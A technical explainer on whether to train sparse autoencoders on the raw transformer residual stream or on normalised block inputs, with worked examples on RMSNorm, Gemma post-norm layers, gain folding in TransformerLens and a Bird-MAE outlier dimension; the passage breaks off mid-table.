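# Placing sparse autoencoders before or after normalisation layers in transformers

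## Normalisation layers, the residual stream and sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activations of a language model. It rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions picked from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction, unlike most raw coordinates of an activation vector, corresponds to something a person can name, such as a topic or a grammatical role.

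To train an SAE, one must first choose where in the model to record activations. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which contain many normalisation layers that rescale vectors to a standard size. Activations recorded just before a normalisation layer keep each vector's original norm (its length, the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates), while those recorded just after it do not. The same text therefore yields two different training sets for the SAE, and possibly two different dictionaries.

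### One block, step by step

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector of d numbers. In the smallest model of Google DeepMind's open Gemma 2 family, d is 2,304. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position to which every later part of the model adds its output. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) describes the stream this way, following Elhage and colleagues (2021).

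Two kinds of block add their outputs to the residual stream. Attention blocks move information between token positions, and MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks process each position separately. Each transformer layer has one attention block followed by one MLP block, so the 26 layers of the smallest Gemma 2 model make 52 additions to the stream.

1. The block takes a copy of the current residual stream vector x. The original stays where it is.
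2. A normalisation layer, the pre-norm layer, rescales the copy. The result is the block's normalised input, n.
3. The block computes its output u from n. In an attention block, several heads work in parallel. Each head gives a weight to the current position and to every earlier one, and takes the weighted average of vectors that it computes from the normalised inputs there. The block then joins the head outputs end to end and multiplies them by an output matrix, W_O. An MLP block multiplies n by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies by a second matrix.
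4. The model adds u to x, and the sum is the residual stream that the next block reads.

In one line, with F for the attention or MLP computation:

x_new = x + F(Norm(x))

*The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) describes this pre-norm layout as the current standard, with one more normalisation after the final layer. From the first block until that last step, each normalisation layer acts only on a copy of the residual stream.

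### LayerNorm and RMSNorm

Two formulas are in common use. Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, introduced the older one, LayerNorm. It subtracts the mean of the vector's coordinates and divides by their standard deviation:

μ = (x₁ + … + x_d) / d

σ² = ((x₁ − μ)² + … + (x_d − μ)²) / d

LayerNorm(x)ᵢ = gᵢ · (xᵢ − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + bᵢ

The small constant ε (10⁻⁶, for example) prevents division by zero. The gain g and the bias b are learned, with one value per coordinate, and are the same for every token. The mean and standard deviation are computed separately from each token's vector.

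Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed a simpler version, RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction of the mean and usually has no bias:

RMS(x) = √((x₁² + … + x_d²) / d)

RMSNorm(x)ᵢ = gᵢ · xᵢ / RMS(x)

They hypothesised that LayerNorm works because of its rescaling and that the centring is unnecessary. In their experiments, RMSNorm performed about as well as LayerNorm and cut running time by 7 to 64 percent, depending on the model. The two formulas agree exactly when the coordinates of x already average zero and the bias is zero. Gemma models use RMSNorm with a gain of 1 + γ, where γ is the stored parameter, as *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) notes for Gemma 2.

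Take the three-number vector x = (1, 5, 7), with all gains at one and all biases at zero. Its root mean square is √(75/3) = 5, so RMSNorm returns (0.2, 1, 1.4). Doubling the vector gives (2, 10, 14), whose root mean square is 10, and RMSNorm again returns (0.2, 1, 1.4). LayerNorm behaves the same way. The mean of x is about 4.33 and the standard deviation about 2.49, which gives (−1.34, 0.27, 1.07). Both statistics double along with the vector, and the output does not move. The result is general: multiplying x by any positive number multiplies the divisor by that number too, and the factor cancels. (The constant ε spoils the cancellation very slightly, which matters only for vectors that are themselves tiny.)

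Before applying the gain, RMSNorm rescales every vector in d dimensions to norm √d, which keeps its direction but discards its length. The example output (0.2, 1, 1.4) therefore has norm √3, and in the smallest Gemma 2 model the norm is √2304 = 48 at every token and in every layer. The gain then stretches some coordinates and shrinks others. With gains of (1, 2, 0.5), the example becomes (0.2, 2, 0.7), and its norm rises from about 1.7 to about 2.1. The normalised inputs that the blocks receive therefore need not all have the same norm, but any differences in norm depend only on the directions of the original vectors.

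### Why the residual stream grows

Adding a block's output u to the stream changes the squared norm like this:

‖x + u‖² = ‖x‖² + 2 x·u + ‖u‖²

The last term is never negative, so the norm can fall only if u points against x strongly enough for the middle term to outweigh the last. An output at right angles to the stream still increases the norm. Figliolia and Millidge argue that in a space of thousands of dimensions, successive outputs are unlikely to keep pointing against the stream, so addition alone biases the norm upwards.

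How fast the stream's norm grows with depth depends on what the blocks write to it. If every block writes a vector of the same length, the norm eventually grows like the square root of the number of blocks when those vectors are at right angles to the stream, and linearly when they point along it. Growth can be faster than linear when later blocks write longer vectors. In *Peri-LN*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained pre-norm models of up to 3.2 billion parameters and found that the variance of the stream's coordinates rose roughly linearly with depth at initialisation, and exponentially once training had progressed. Among released models, the norm grows 4.3-fold in GPT-2 small but only 1.5-fold in Gemma 2 2B across the layers that *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) analyses.

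Pre-norm layers make the length of x hard to manage. A block receives the same n whether x has norm 10 or norm 100, so an MLP block produces the same u in both cases. Adding that u may change the direction of x a lot when x is short and almost not at all when x is long. Figliolia and Millidge point out that a block can match its output to the stream's typical norm but not to the norm of a particular token. Erasing old content is hard for much the same reason, because a block would have to write the exact negative of a component whose absolute size is missing from its input.

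McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) conclude in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* that the forward computation depends far more on the direction of the residual stream than on its scale. Scale still matters because, although the stream's norm doesn't affect the normalised input to the next block, it affects the relative weight of that block's output when the model adds it to the stream.

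### The second normalisation in Gemma 2 and Gemma 3

Gemma models have an extra step. As Google DeepMind's *Gemma 2* (2024) explains, RMSNorm acts on both the input and the output of every attention and MLP block, in order to stabilise training. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes the same arrangement for the next generation. The layer on the output side is the post-norm layer, and it sits between the block's computation and the addition:

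x_new = x + Norm_post(F(Norm_pre(x)))

The residual stream itself is still unnormalised. The post-norm layer controls the size of each contribution, giving every attention or MLP output a norm of √d before the gain is applied, whatever F produced. Kim and colleagues note that if each contribution has roughly constant variance, the variance of the stream rises by about that amount per block, so it grows linearly rather than exponentially. The variance of each contribution is only roughly constant because training can change the gain. In their own models of this type, the gains of the output-side layers began near 1 and diverged from each other with depth.

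"Post-norm" also has an older meaning, and the two are easy to confuse. The original transformer of 2017 normalised after the addition, as the formula in *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) shows:

x_new = Norm(x + F(x))

In the 2017 Post-LN design, the normalisation layer acts on the sum of the residual stream and the block's output. This returns the stream to a standard size after every block, so no unscaled vector runs through the network. A Gemma post-norm layer acts only on the block's output. Other authors give Gemma's layout a different name to avoid confusion. Kim and colleagues call it "Peri-LN" and keep "Post-LN" for the 2017 design, while Figliolia and Millidge call it "sandwich norm".

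### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns a recorded activation x into a long list of mostly zero numbers, f, and the decoder turns that list back into an approximation of x. In the notation of Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, a large open collection of SAEs for Gemma 2, with φ for the activation function:

f = φ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

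The list f has many more entries than x has coordinates. The dictionaries in Gemma Scope have from about 16,000 to about a million entries, for vectors of a few thousand numbers. Each entry, called a latent, has an encoder direction and a decoder direction. The encoder direction is the latent's row of W_enc, and it detects a pattern in x. The SAE adds the decoder direction, the latent's column of W_dec, to the reconstruction in proportion to the latent's value.

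Training minimises a sum of two terms:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second counts the nonzero entries of f, and the coefficient λ sets the penalty for each active latent. Without this penalty, training would not push the SAE to use few latents. Early SAEs penalised the sum of the latent values (an L1 penalty) because a count changes in jumps and so provides no useful gradient. Lieberum and colleagues penalise the count itself and use an approximate gradient for training. They also fix the norm of every decoder direction at one. This constraint is essential under an L1 penalty, since an SAE could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking the latent values and lengthening the decoder directions to match.

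Three activation functions are common:

- ReLU sets negative values to zero and keeps the rest.
- TopK keeps the K largest values and sets all others to zero.
- JumpReLU keeps a value only if it exceeds a learned threshold, which each latent has for itself.

These SAEs have no normalisation layer, unlike the transformer blocks around them. Suppose a JumpReLU latent has encoder direction (0, 0.6, 0.8), no bias and a threshold of 10. On the earlier vector (1, 5, 7) it computes 3 + 5.6 = 8.6 and does not activate. On the doubled vector (2, 10, 14) it computes 17.2 and activates. The next transformer block receives the same normalised input in both cases, and an SAE on the normalised vector would compute 1.72 both times. A TopK SAE without biases would choose the same latents for both raw vectors, but the squared error would still give more weight to the longer one, because a 10 percent reconstruction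 error produces four times the squared error when the vector is twice as long.

### Measuring a dictionary

Lieberum and colleagues evaluate each SAE on sparsity and fidelity, and train several with different values of λ to measure the trade-off between the two.

L0, the average number of latents active per token, measures sparsity. An L0 of 50 means the SAE describes a typical activation with 50 dictionary directions.

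The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) measures fidelity to the activation. It divides the SAE's average squared error by the error of always predicting the mean activation, x̄:

FVU = average of ‖x − x̂‖² / average of ‖x − x̄‖²

A fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) of zero means the reconstruction is perfect, and an FVU of one means it is no better than always guessing the mean activation. FVU is a ratio, so multiplying every activation and reconstruction by the same constant doesn't change it.

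Delta loss measures fidelity to the model's behaviour. It is the increase in the language model's next-token prediction loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activation. The two fidelity measures can disagree, since a small error in a direction that later blocks use heavily may raise the loss more than a large error elsewhere. For both measures, Lieberum and colleagues used 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens, excluding padding and start- and end-of-text markers. They caution that the field has no agreed measure of an SAE's quality.

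Dead latents never activate on a large sample of text, and they take up room in the dictionary without contributing anything. With a plain ReLU they tend to stay dead, because a latent whose output is zero on every token receives no gradient from the reconstruction error. The number counted as dead depends on the sample, because a latent for something very rare may appear dead over a million tokens but activate within a hundred million.

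### Recording points

Each step of a block produces a vector on which someone could train an SAE. The Gemma Scope collection and its successor for Gemma 3, described in *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), place their SAEs at three of the five points below. The vectors differ in size. In the smallest Gemma 2 model, the residual stream has 2,304 coordinates, while the joined outputs of the eight attention heads have 2,048, or 256 per head. In the table, z stands for the joined head outputs, and u for the output of an attention or MLP block before any post-norm layer.

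| Recording point | Vector | What determines its norm |
|---|---|---|
| Raw residual stream, between blocks | x | The sum of everything added so far; tends to grow with depth and differs between tokens |
| Normalised input to a block | n = Norm_pre(x) | √d before the gain; after the gain, direction alone (plus the bias, in LayerNorm) |
| Attention head outputs before the output matrix | z | The attention weights and the vectors they average; no normalisation layer acts on z itself |
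| Block output before a post-norm layer | u = W_O z, or u = MLP(n) | The block's weights and its input; in models without post-norm layers, this is the vector that joins the stream |
| Block output after a post-norm layer (Gemma 2 and Gemma 3) | Norm_post(u) | √d before the gain; after the gain, direction alone; this is the vector that joins the stream |

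## Choosing between the raw residual stream and the normalised input to a block

A single normalisation layer turns the raw residual stream, x, into the normalised input, n, which goes to one block. For an MLP block, n is the entire input at that token position, so a dictionary trained on n describes what the block computes from. The raw stream continues past the block. Every later block, and the final step that predicts the next token, receives a rescaled version of it with further additions. A dictionary trained on x therefore describes the model's whole state at that position and depth, and editing x at layer 9 changes the input to everything above layer 9.

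### The case for the normalised input

A block's output does not depend on the norm of the raw residual stream vector x, but an SAE trained on x has to reproduce that norm, and vectors with larger norms have more influence on its training. For someone who only wants to know what the block responds to, reproducing the norm is wasted effort, which training the SAE on the normalised input n avoids.

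Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, measured how little the norm matters in the open model Qwen3-8B. At each of three layers, they took 500 random pairs of tokens, each pair drawn from two different prompts, and split each token's raw activation into its direction and its norm. They then replaced either the direction or the norm of one token's activation with that of its partner, left the other component unchanged, and ran the rest of the model. They measured the damage with KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, comparing the altered next-token predictions with the original ones.

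Naihin and Stambler report that exchanging directions changed the predictions 219 times as much as exchanging norms, but they do not name the layer. Across layers 9, 18 and 27, the ratio rose with depth from 87 to 2,560, so 219 is probably the value for layer 18. Elsewhere they give a ratio of only about 10 for layer 18, so its size must depend heavily on the details of the measurement. They take the larger effect of direction as support for cosine-scored SAEs, whose encoders discount the norm.

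The comparison is less even than it looks. Suppose two tokens have norms of 400 and 360 and point at right angles to each other. Giving the first token the second's direction moves its vector a distance of about 566, while giving it the second's norm moves it by 40. For small changes, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the distance, so a fourteenfold difference in distance could produce a ratio of about 200 even in a model that was equally sensitive to both kinds of change. (A direction swap is not a small change, so this is only a rough guide.)

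A second test in the same appendix used much larger norm changes. Naihin and Stambler replaced a single token's direction with a random one, and compared the damage with that from multiplying its norm by factors between 0.5 and 5. Replacing the direction did 2.2 times as much damage at layer 9, 3.5 times as much at layer 18 and 11.6 times as much at layer 27. At layer 9, then, a large change in norm did almost half as much damage as wiping out the token's content, which is surprising if no block ever receives the norm.

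### How the norm affects later layers

The norm comes back into play when the model adds a block's output to the stream. If the output u is at right angles to x, the stream turns by an angle θ, where

tan θ = ‖u‖ / ‖x‖

Suppose an MLP block adds a vector u of norm 20, perpendicular to the residual stream. A stream of norm 50 turns by about 22 degrees, since tan θ is 0.4, and a stream of norm 400 turns by about 3 degrees, since tan θ is 0.05. If the two streams pointed the same way beforehand, the block adds the same u to both, but they then point in different directions and the next block receives different inputs. Naihin and Stambler report similar norms in Qwen3-8B, with typical values of about 58 at layer 9 and 407 at layer 27.

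The difference builds up over several blocks. If both streams receive ten additions of norm 20, all at right angles to the original vector and to each other, the short stream ends up about 52 degrees from its original direction and the long one about 9 degrees. The norm at one layer therefore affects how much of the stream's current content remains after later layers. Figliolia and Millidge describe pre-norm layers as an "implicit inhibitor" for this reason.

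This also explains the trend with depth in both of Naihin and Stambler's tests. They note that in deeper layers, fewer blocks remain in which the norm could influence direction. Rescaling the stream just before the final normalisation, when no blocks remain, would change nothing. The swap test therefore supports the claim that the norm doesn't affect what the next block computes, but its results at different depths also fit the claim that the norm affects later blocks indirectly.

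In real models, block outputs point partly along or against the stream. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) measured the size of each block's output and its angle to the stream in Llama 3.1 70B, using ten school mathematics problems. Relative to the stream, the outputs stayed about the same size through the first half of the network, dropped sharply near the middle and grew again only in the last few layers. After the earliest layers, outputs in the first half mostly pointed somewhat against the stream, which would erase existing content, while those in the second half pointed somewhat along it.

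An output that points partly along the stream lengthens it more and turns it less. An output of norm 20 added to a stream of norm 50 turns it by about 12 degrees if the two are at 45 degrees, compared with about 22 degrees if they are perpendicular. The later blocks of Llama 3.1 70B therefore turn the stream less than the norms of their outputs alone would suggest. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) tracks the same two quantities in models from the Qwen, Phi, Llama, GPT-2 and Pythia families, and also reports that the first few and the final layers contribute much more than those in between.

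In principle, later blocks could make up for a longer stream by writing longer vectors. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) calculates that a block needs an output of norm about 10 to overwrite the sum of 100 independent contributions of norm 1. Csordás et al. and Figliolia and Millidge both point out that weight decay, which is routinely used to shrink the weights during training, works against such large outputs.

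How much the argument matters for an SAE depends on how much norms vary between tokens at the same layer. If every token at layer 18 had the same norm, a single constant would supply everything that normalisation removed. The two Qwen3-8B tests together suggest that most pairs of tokens have similar norms, because large changes in norm do real damage but swapping the norms of random tokens does little. A few tokens, however, have far longer vectors than the rest.

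### Neurons that act through the final normalisation

Some models also use the division itself to adjust their confidence. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) examines "entropy neurons", MLP units that write to the stream in directions that contribute little to the output of the unembedding, the matrix that converts the final normalised vector into a score for every possible next token. Writing in such a direction makes the stream vector longer, so the final LayerNorm divides by a larger number. This brings the scores closer together and makes the model's prediction less confident.

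For example, a stream might have a component of 30 in directions that affect the scores and 40 in a direction that does not. Its norm is 50, so the useful component is 0.6 of the normalised vector's length. If an entropy neuron doubles the other component to 80, the norm rises to about 85 and the useful component's share falls to about 0.35, even though that component is still 30 in the raw stream.

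*Confidence Regulation Neurons* tests this by holding the LayerNorm divisor fixed. Doing so removed a substantial part of the effect of six entropy neurons, and in some cases all but a small fraction of it. The effects of 100 randomly chosen neurons depended much less on the divisor. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) instead uses versions of GPT-2 that have no LayerNorm. In the original GPT-2 Medium, disabling the top three entropy neurons lowered the entropy of the predictions, a measure of their uncertainty, by more than 3 percent, but changed the loss by only 0.1 percent. In the version without LayerNorm, disabling them changed neither.

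Normalised vectors still carry this information, because the neuron changes the stream's direction as well as its norm, and the change in direction survives normalisation. But the change would be harder to trace to its cause in a dictionary trained on normalised vectors. One latent could grow on the raw stream while the others stayed the same, whereas after normalisation all the others would shrink too.

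### What a dictionary on the normalised input cannot do

The decoder directions of a dictionary trained on n belong to the input space of one block. The pre-norm layer multiplies each coordinate by its gain, so a direction in n generally corresponds to a different direction in x. With RMSNorm, dividing each coordinate by its gain converts the direction back. With the earlier example's gains of (1, 2, 0.5), the direction (0, 0.8, 0.6) in the block's input corresponds to (0, 0.4, 1.2) in the stream, so the largest coordinate changes from the second to the third.

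Each block has its own gains, so even the attention and MLP blocks of a single layer need separate coordinate conversions. Covering every block input in the smallest Gemma 2 model would take 52 dictionaries, each with its own coordinates.

Edits to n also have a short reach. If a researcher replaces n with its reconstruction n̂, the block's output changes but the original x stays in the stream:

x_new = x + F(n̂)

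Replacing the raw stream with a reconstruction x̂ changes both terms:

x_new = x̂ + F(Norm(x̂))

If a researcher removes a concept from the input to the MLP block in layer 9, the concept is still present in x, and the attention block in layer 10 receives it much as before. Removing it from the rest of the computation would take a separate edit at every later block. This isolation is useful for studying one block, because the edit can change only that block's contribution. It complicates comparisons of the two placements, however, because an equally poor reconstruction does less harm when only one block receives it.

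The last problem is that normalisation removes the norm of x. In the earlier example, (1, 5, 7) and (2, 10, 14) both became (0.2, 1, 1.4), so even a perfect reconstruction of that vector isn't enough to determine which input produced it. Saving the root mean square of x alongside n when recording solves this and adds one number per token. If the saved value is 5 and the gains are one, multiplying n by 5 gives back (1, 5, 7). LayerNorm also requires saving the mean.

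Raw activations x are safer to store when the purpose is still undecided, because the model's own normalisation layer can compute the normalised input n from them later.

### Where researchers record

Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, trained a single SAE on the raw stream after every layer, treating each layer's vector as a separate training example. They left out the embeddings that enter the first layer and took the last layer's vector before the final normalisation, because they wanted to study how attention and MLP blocks process intermediate representations. They chose the stream because it preserves information from layer to layer, and for the same reason they expected a latent that became active at one layer to stay active at later ones.

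Over a large sample of text, individual latents were active at several layers. But for any one token, a latent was often active at only one layer, and that layer could change from token to token. So even though all layers share a residual stream, the same latent may not describe a piece of content at every layer.

Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, trained 24 SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 small, one before each of its 12 attention blocks and one before each of its 12 MLP blocks. They trained 12 more on the attention outputs. Each SAE had 24,576 latents and was trained on a billion tokens. Recording the stream a second time in each layer is useful because the attention block changes it before the MLP block receives it.

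Ge and colleagues trained their residual-stream SAEs on vectors from the raw stream, but first rescaled each vector to a norm of √768, or about 27.7. This approach falls between the two options. The rescaling discards the original norm, as a pre-norm layer would, but keeps the stream's own coordinates, with no gain applied.

Ge and colleagues traced circuits by decomposing what each block writes to the residual stream. Once a sparse dictionary describes the token embedding and each block's output, a stream vector can be written as a sum of contributions from earlier latents, the position embedding and some reconstruction error. One can then calculate how much each latent contributes to a later one. A dictionary trained on the stream itself describes the total but does not show which block supplied each part.

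Naihin and Stambler also train on the raw stream, even though they argue that the norm is irrelevant to later blocks. They correct for the norm inside the encoder and do not test SAEs on normalised inputs. Their results are therefore evidence about how an SAE should treat the norm, but not about whether moving the recording point would work as well.

### Matching the recording point to the purpose

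The choice may hardly matter for probing. A probe is a simple model, usually linear, trained to predict a known property from activations. Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, used probes that recover a sentence's grammatical tree. The probe is a matrix B that multiplies each word's activation vector x. It is fitted so that the squared distance between Bx for two words matches the number of links between them in the tree.

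Most of LayerNorm makes no difference to such a probe. The bias cancels when one vector is subtracted from another, and B can absorb the centring and the gain because both are fixed linear operations. Only the division by each token's standard deviation matters, because no fixed matrix can reproduce it. Comparing probes on x and n therefore isolates the effect of that division.

In GPT-2, the choice made very little difference. At their best layers, probes on the raw stream recovered 77.55 percent of the tree's links and probes on the normalised vectors recovered 77.41 percent. Averaged over all recording points, the raw stream was ahead by half a percentage point. The gap exceeded 1.5 points only in the deepest part of the model, where the raw norms grow sharply. Vigneaux and colleagues tested only one small model and one kind of property, so a property that correlates with the norm could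 behave differently.

Steering means adding a direction to the activations in order to change the model's behaviour, and the raw stream suits it because the change reaches all later blocks. The strength of the push has to take the norm into account. For RMSNorm with a gain of one, a small addition δ changes the next block's input by approximately

(√d / ‖x‖) · δ⊥

where δ⊥ is the part of δ at right angles to x. The same push therefore has an eighth of the effect on a stream of norm 400 as on one of norm 50. To turn every token by a similar angle, a researcher can scale the push to each token's norm.

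Gradients also shrink as the residual stream vector gets longer. McClendon and colleagues disabled large coordinates one at a time at the token with the most extreme activations, and the size of the gradient multiplied by the root mean square of the vector stayed between 0.89 and 0.95. A small gradient at a long vector may therefore reflect the vector's length, so it does not show that the vector's content is unimportant.

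Whole-model replacement is the most demanding use. The SAE's reconstruction replaces the real residual stream, often at several layers in one run, and all later layers must compute from it. Even one replacement can raise the prediction loss substantially. With 32 active latents, the multi-layer SAEs of Lawson and colleagues raised it by 0.40 to 0.57 in five Pythia models and by 1.48 in Gemma 2 2B.

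Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, studied SAEs trained at several layers. Much of the residual stream at a later layer comes from earlier layers, so separate dictionaries learn the same content repeatedly. They instead fitted a linear map to predict the later activation from the earlier one, and trained the later SAE only on the prediction error. They compared this method with ordinary raw-stream SAEs by replacing four layers of Pythia-1.4B.

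The ordinary SAEs explained 82 to 90 percent of the variance, compared with 78 to 86 percent for the new method. But when every SAE received clean activations from an unaltered run, the new method gave the lower loss at every sparsity level. Its lowest loss was 2.398, compared with 2.260 for the intact model. In a realistic run, where each SAE receives activations that earlier replacements have disturbed, the ordinary SAEs did better when few latents were active, and the new method did better with 160 or 320 active latents per layer.

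Poduval and colleagues also found that the harm from replacing all four layers with ordinary SAEs differed greatly from the sum of the harms from replacing each layer alone. Good scores at single layers are therefore a poor guide to how well a set of raw-stream dictionaries will perform together.

| Purpose | Recording point | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Probing for a known property | Either, with the raw stream as the default | A linear probe can absorb the gain, and normalised vectors can be computed later from saved raw ones |
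| Steering | Raw residual stream | The edit reaches every later block; its strength should follow the token's norm |
| Explaining one block | Normalised input to that block | The block's output depends on this vector (for attention, also on those at earlier positions) and not on the norm of x |
| Whole-model replacement | Raw residual stream at selected layers | The reconstruction replaces the full state; measure the loss with all the chosen layers replaced together |

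## Recording normalised inputs: learned gains, outlier dimensions and special tokens

A researcher recording "after the normalisation layer" can use either the rescaled vector r, before the gain, or the block's normalised input n, after the gain.

r = x / RMS(x)

n = g ⊙ r

The symbol ⊙ means coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication. In the earlier example, with x = (1, 5, 7) and gains of (1, 2, 0.5), r is (0.2, 1, 1.4) and n is (0.2, 2, 0.7). Interpretability software may return either r or n, and an SAE trained on r will generally give wrong results on n.

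### Folding the gain into the next weights

The two vectors are easy to mix up because of a routine simplification called folding, which moves the gain out of the normalisation layer and into the weights that follow. In an MLP block, the first step after the pre-norm layer is a matrix multiplication, Wn + c. Multiplying each coordinate by its gain is the same as multiplying by a diagonal matrix, so

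Wn + c = W(diag(g) r) + c = (W diag(g)) r + c

The matrix W_eff = W diag(g) is W with each column multiplied by the matching gain. Replacing W with W_eff and setting every gain to one gives the same result. If one row of W is (1, 1, 2), its product with n is 0.2 + 2 + 1.4 = 3.6. The matching row of W_eff is (1, 2, 1), and its product with r is also 0.2 + 2 + 1.4 = 3.6.

Everything later in the model depends on these products, so the model's predictions stay the same, apart from rounding. But the vector a researcher records, which passes from the normalisation layer to the matrix, has changed from (0.2, 2, 0.7) to (0.2, 1, 1.4).

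The gain has to be folded into every matrix that multiplies the layer's output. In an attention block, these are the query, key and value matrices. Folding also requires a matrix multiplication to come next, so it can't remove the gain of a Gemma post-norm layer, whose output is added to the residual stream. Many authors fold the gain without much comment. For example, *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) leaves the gain out of its formula for RMSNorm because the next matrix can absorb it. Some transcoders work only with folded weights.

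A linear probe can absorb the gain just as the next matrix does, but an SAE can't, because its training loss depends on the size of each coordinate. If the reconstruction of r has an error e, the matching error in n is g ⊙ e, and the squared error becomes

g₁²e₁² + g₂²e₂² + … + g_d²e_d²

With gains of (1, 2, 0.5), an error in the second coordinate counts four times as much in the loss on n as in the loss on r, and an error in the third counts a quarter as much, so training favours reducing different errors in the two SAEs.

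Neither set of priorities is clearly right. Doubling a gain and halving the matching column of W leaves the model's function unchanged but alters n, so n depends partly on an arbitrary split between gain and weights. TransformerLens, a widely used open-source library for inspecting transformers, folds the gain into the next matrix for this reason. Its documentation, *further comments*, argues that it never makes sense to treat the two separately. The rescaled vector r avoids the arbitrary split but gives full weight to coordinates that the block nearly ignores, which can ruin an SAE.

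### LayerNorm's bias and mean subtraction

LayerNorm adds a bias b after the gain. If r now stands for the centred and rescaled vector, the same algebra gives

W(g ⊙ r + b) + c = (W diag(g)) r + (c + Wb)

The bias therefore moves into the constant term. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) uses these two substitutions and also simplifies the mean subtraction. Subtracting the mean removes the part of x that points along the all-ones vector (1, 1, …, 1). The coordinates of r then sum to zero, so adding the same number to every entry in a row of the next matrix doesn't change that row's product with r. For example, with r = (−1.34, 0.27, 1.07), the row (3, 1, 2) and the centred row (1, −1, 0) both give −1.61.

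Researchers can also centre the weights that write to the residual stream, so that every addition to the stream has a mean of zero. This doesn't change any block's input, because LayerNorm subtracts the mean anyway, but it does change the raw stream. For example, the vector (1, 5, 7) becomes (−3.33, 0.67, 2.67), so a raw-stream SAE trained before centring would receive unfamiliar vectors. This step doesn't work for RMSNorm models, because the mean contributes to the divisor. In this example, centring would reduce the root mean square from 5 to about 2.5 and change the block's input.

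After all this, only the division by each token's own scale remains.

### What TransformerLens records

TransformerLens lets users record or edit activations at named points called hooks. Each normalisation layer has one called hook_normalized. The library's fold_ln option folds the gain and bias as described above.

In the unfolded case, shown in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/components/layer_norm.py* (2026), the layer subtracts the mean, divides by the scale, passes the result through hook_normalized, and then multiplies by the gain and adds the bias. A comment in the code describes the hook as being on the layer's output, but the layer applies the gain and bias after the hook. RMSNorm follows the same order in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/components/rms_norm.py* (2026). The folded version, in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/components/layer_norm_pre.py*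 (2026), stops after the division, so its hook captures the layer's whole output.

In these components, hook_normalized returns r whether or not fold_ln is on. The block receives the same r if fold_ln is on, but g ⊙ r + b if it is off. Anyone who wants the latter vector has to apply the gain and bias to the recorded r or record the layer's full output.

The default has also changed between versions. Older code loaded models with folded and centred weights. According to TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode*, the newer loader keeps the original weights until the user calls `enable_compatibility_mode()`. For a LayerNorm model such as GPT-2, raw-stream datasets from old and new scripts may therefore differ by each token's mean. After a call to `enable_compatibility_mode()`, `hook_mlp_in` records the raw stream despite its name, because it sits before the pre-norm layer.

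Gemma models use a gain of 1 + w, where w is the stored parameter, so 1 must be added to w before folding. In vLLM, a library for running language models, w starts at zero, so folding w alone would set to zero every coordinate where w is still zero.

### An outlier dimension in Bird-MAE

OSU NLP Group's *Debugging Bird-MAE Activations* describes a case in which recording after the gain made an SAE trainable. TopK SAEs trained on the raw residual stream of Bird-MAE, a 24-layer transformer for birdsong, had about 80 percent dead latents from the start of training.

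To find the cause, the developer compared Bird-MAE with DINOv3, an image model whose activations were known to be well behaved. They recorded 300,000 vectors of 1,024 dimensions from layer 14 of each model and plotted all the values in a histogram. Bird-MAE had a second cluster of much larger values, all from dimension 296 (zero-based index 295 in the code). Values in that dimension ranged from about 2,550 to 4,625.

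They then followed dimension 296 through the network for one recording, averaging over its 256 tokens. It was normal on entering the first layer, rose to about 2,200 after that layer, and never came back down. Most of the other dimensions stayed between −10 and 10 throughout. The outputs of the attention blocks were mostly ordinary, but the first MLP block produced an extreme value. The weights that write to dimension 296 in that block's second matrix were abnormally large.

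A rough calculation shows how one outlier coordinate could leave most of a dictionary's latents inactive. Suppose the outlier, in dimension 296, is 3,000, the other 1,023 coordinates have size 5 with mixed signs, and each encoder direction starts as a random unit vector with entries of around 1/32. The outlier then contributes about 94 to a typical latent's value, and all the other coordinates together contribute about 5. TopK selects the latents with the largest weights on dimension 296 for nearly every token, and the rest never activate. Subtracting the average activation first would help but might not be enough, because a token whose outlier was 500 away from the mean would still contribute about 16.

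The fix was to record activations after the second LayerNorm in each layer, which feeds the MLP block. Its learned gain for dimension 296 is close to zero and its bias is about one, so that dimension reaches the MLP as a nearly constant small number. OSU NLP Group reports that training then worked normally, but doesn't give the gain's exact value or a new count of dead latents.

### Why the remedy depends on the gain

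The division alone would not have helped. With one coordinate at 3,000 and 1,023 at 5, the root mean square is

√((3,000² + 1,023 × 5²) / 1,024) ≈ 93.9

Dividing by the root mean square reduces the outlier to about 32, the largest value possible in 1,024 dimensions, and the other coordinates to about 0.05. The outlier is still 600 times as large as the rest and accounts for 99.7 percent of the squared norm. The table continues the example, assuming a gain of 0.001 for the outlier and 1 for everything else. It ignores LayerNorm's bias and its mean subtraction, which barely affects the outlier.

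| Recorded vector | Outlier | Other coordinates | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw stream, x | 3,000 | 5 | 600 |
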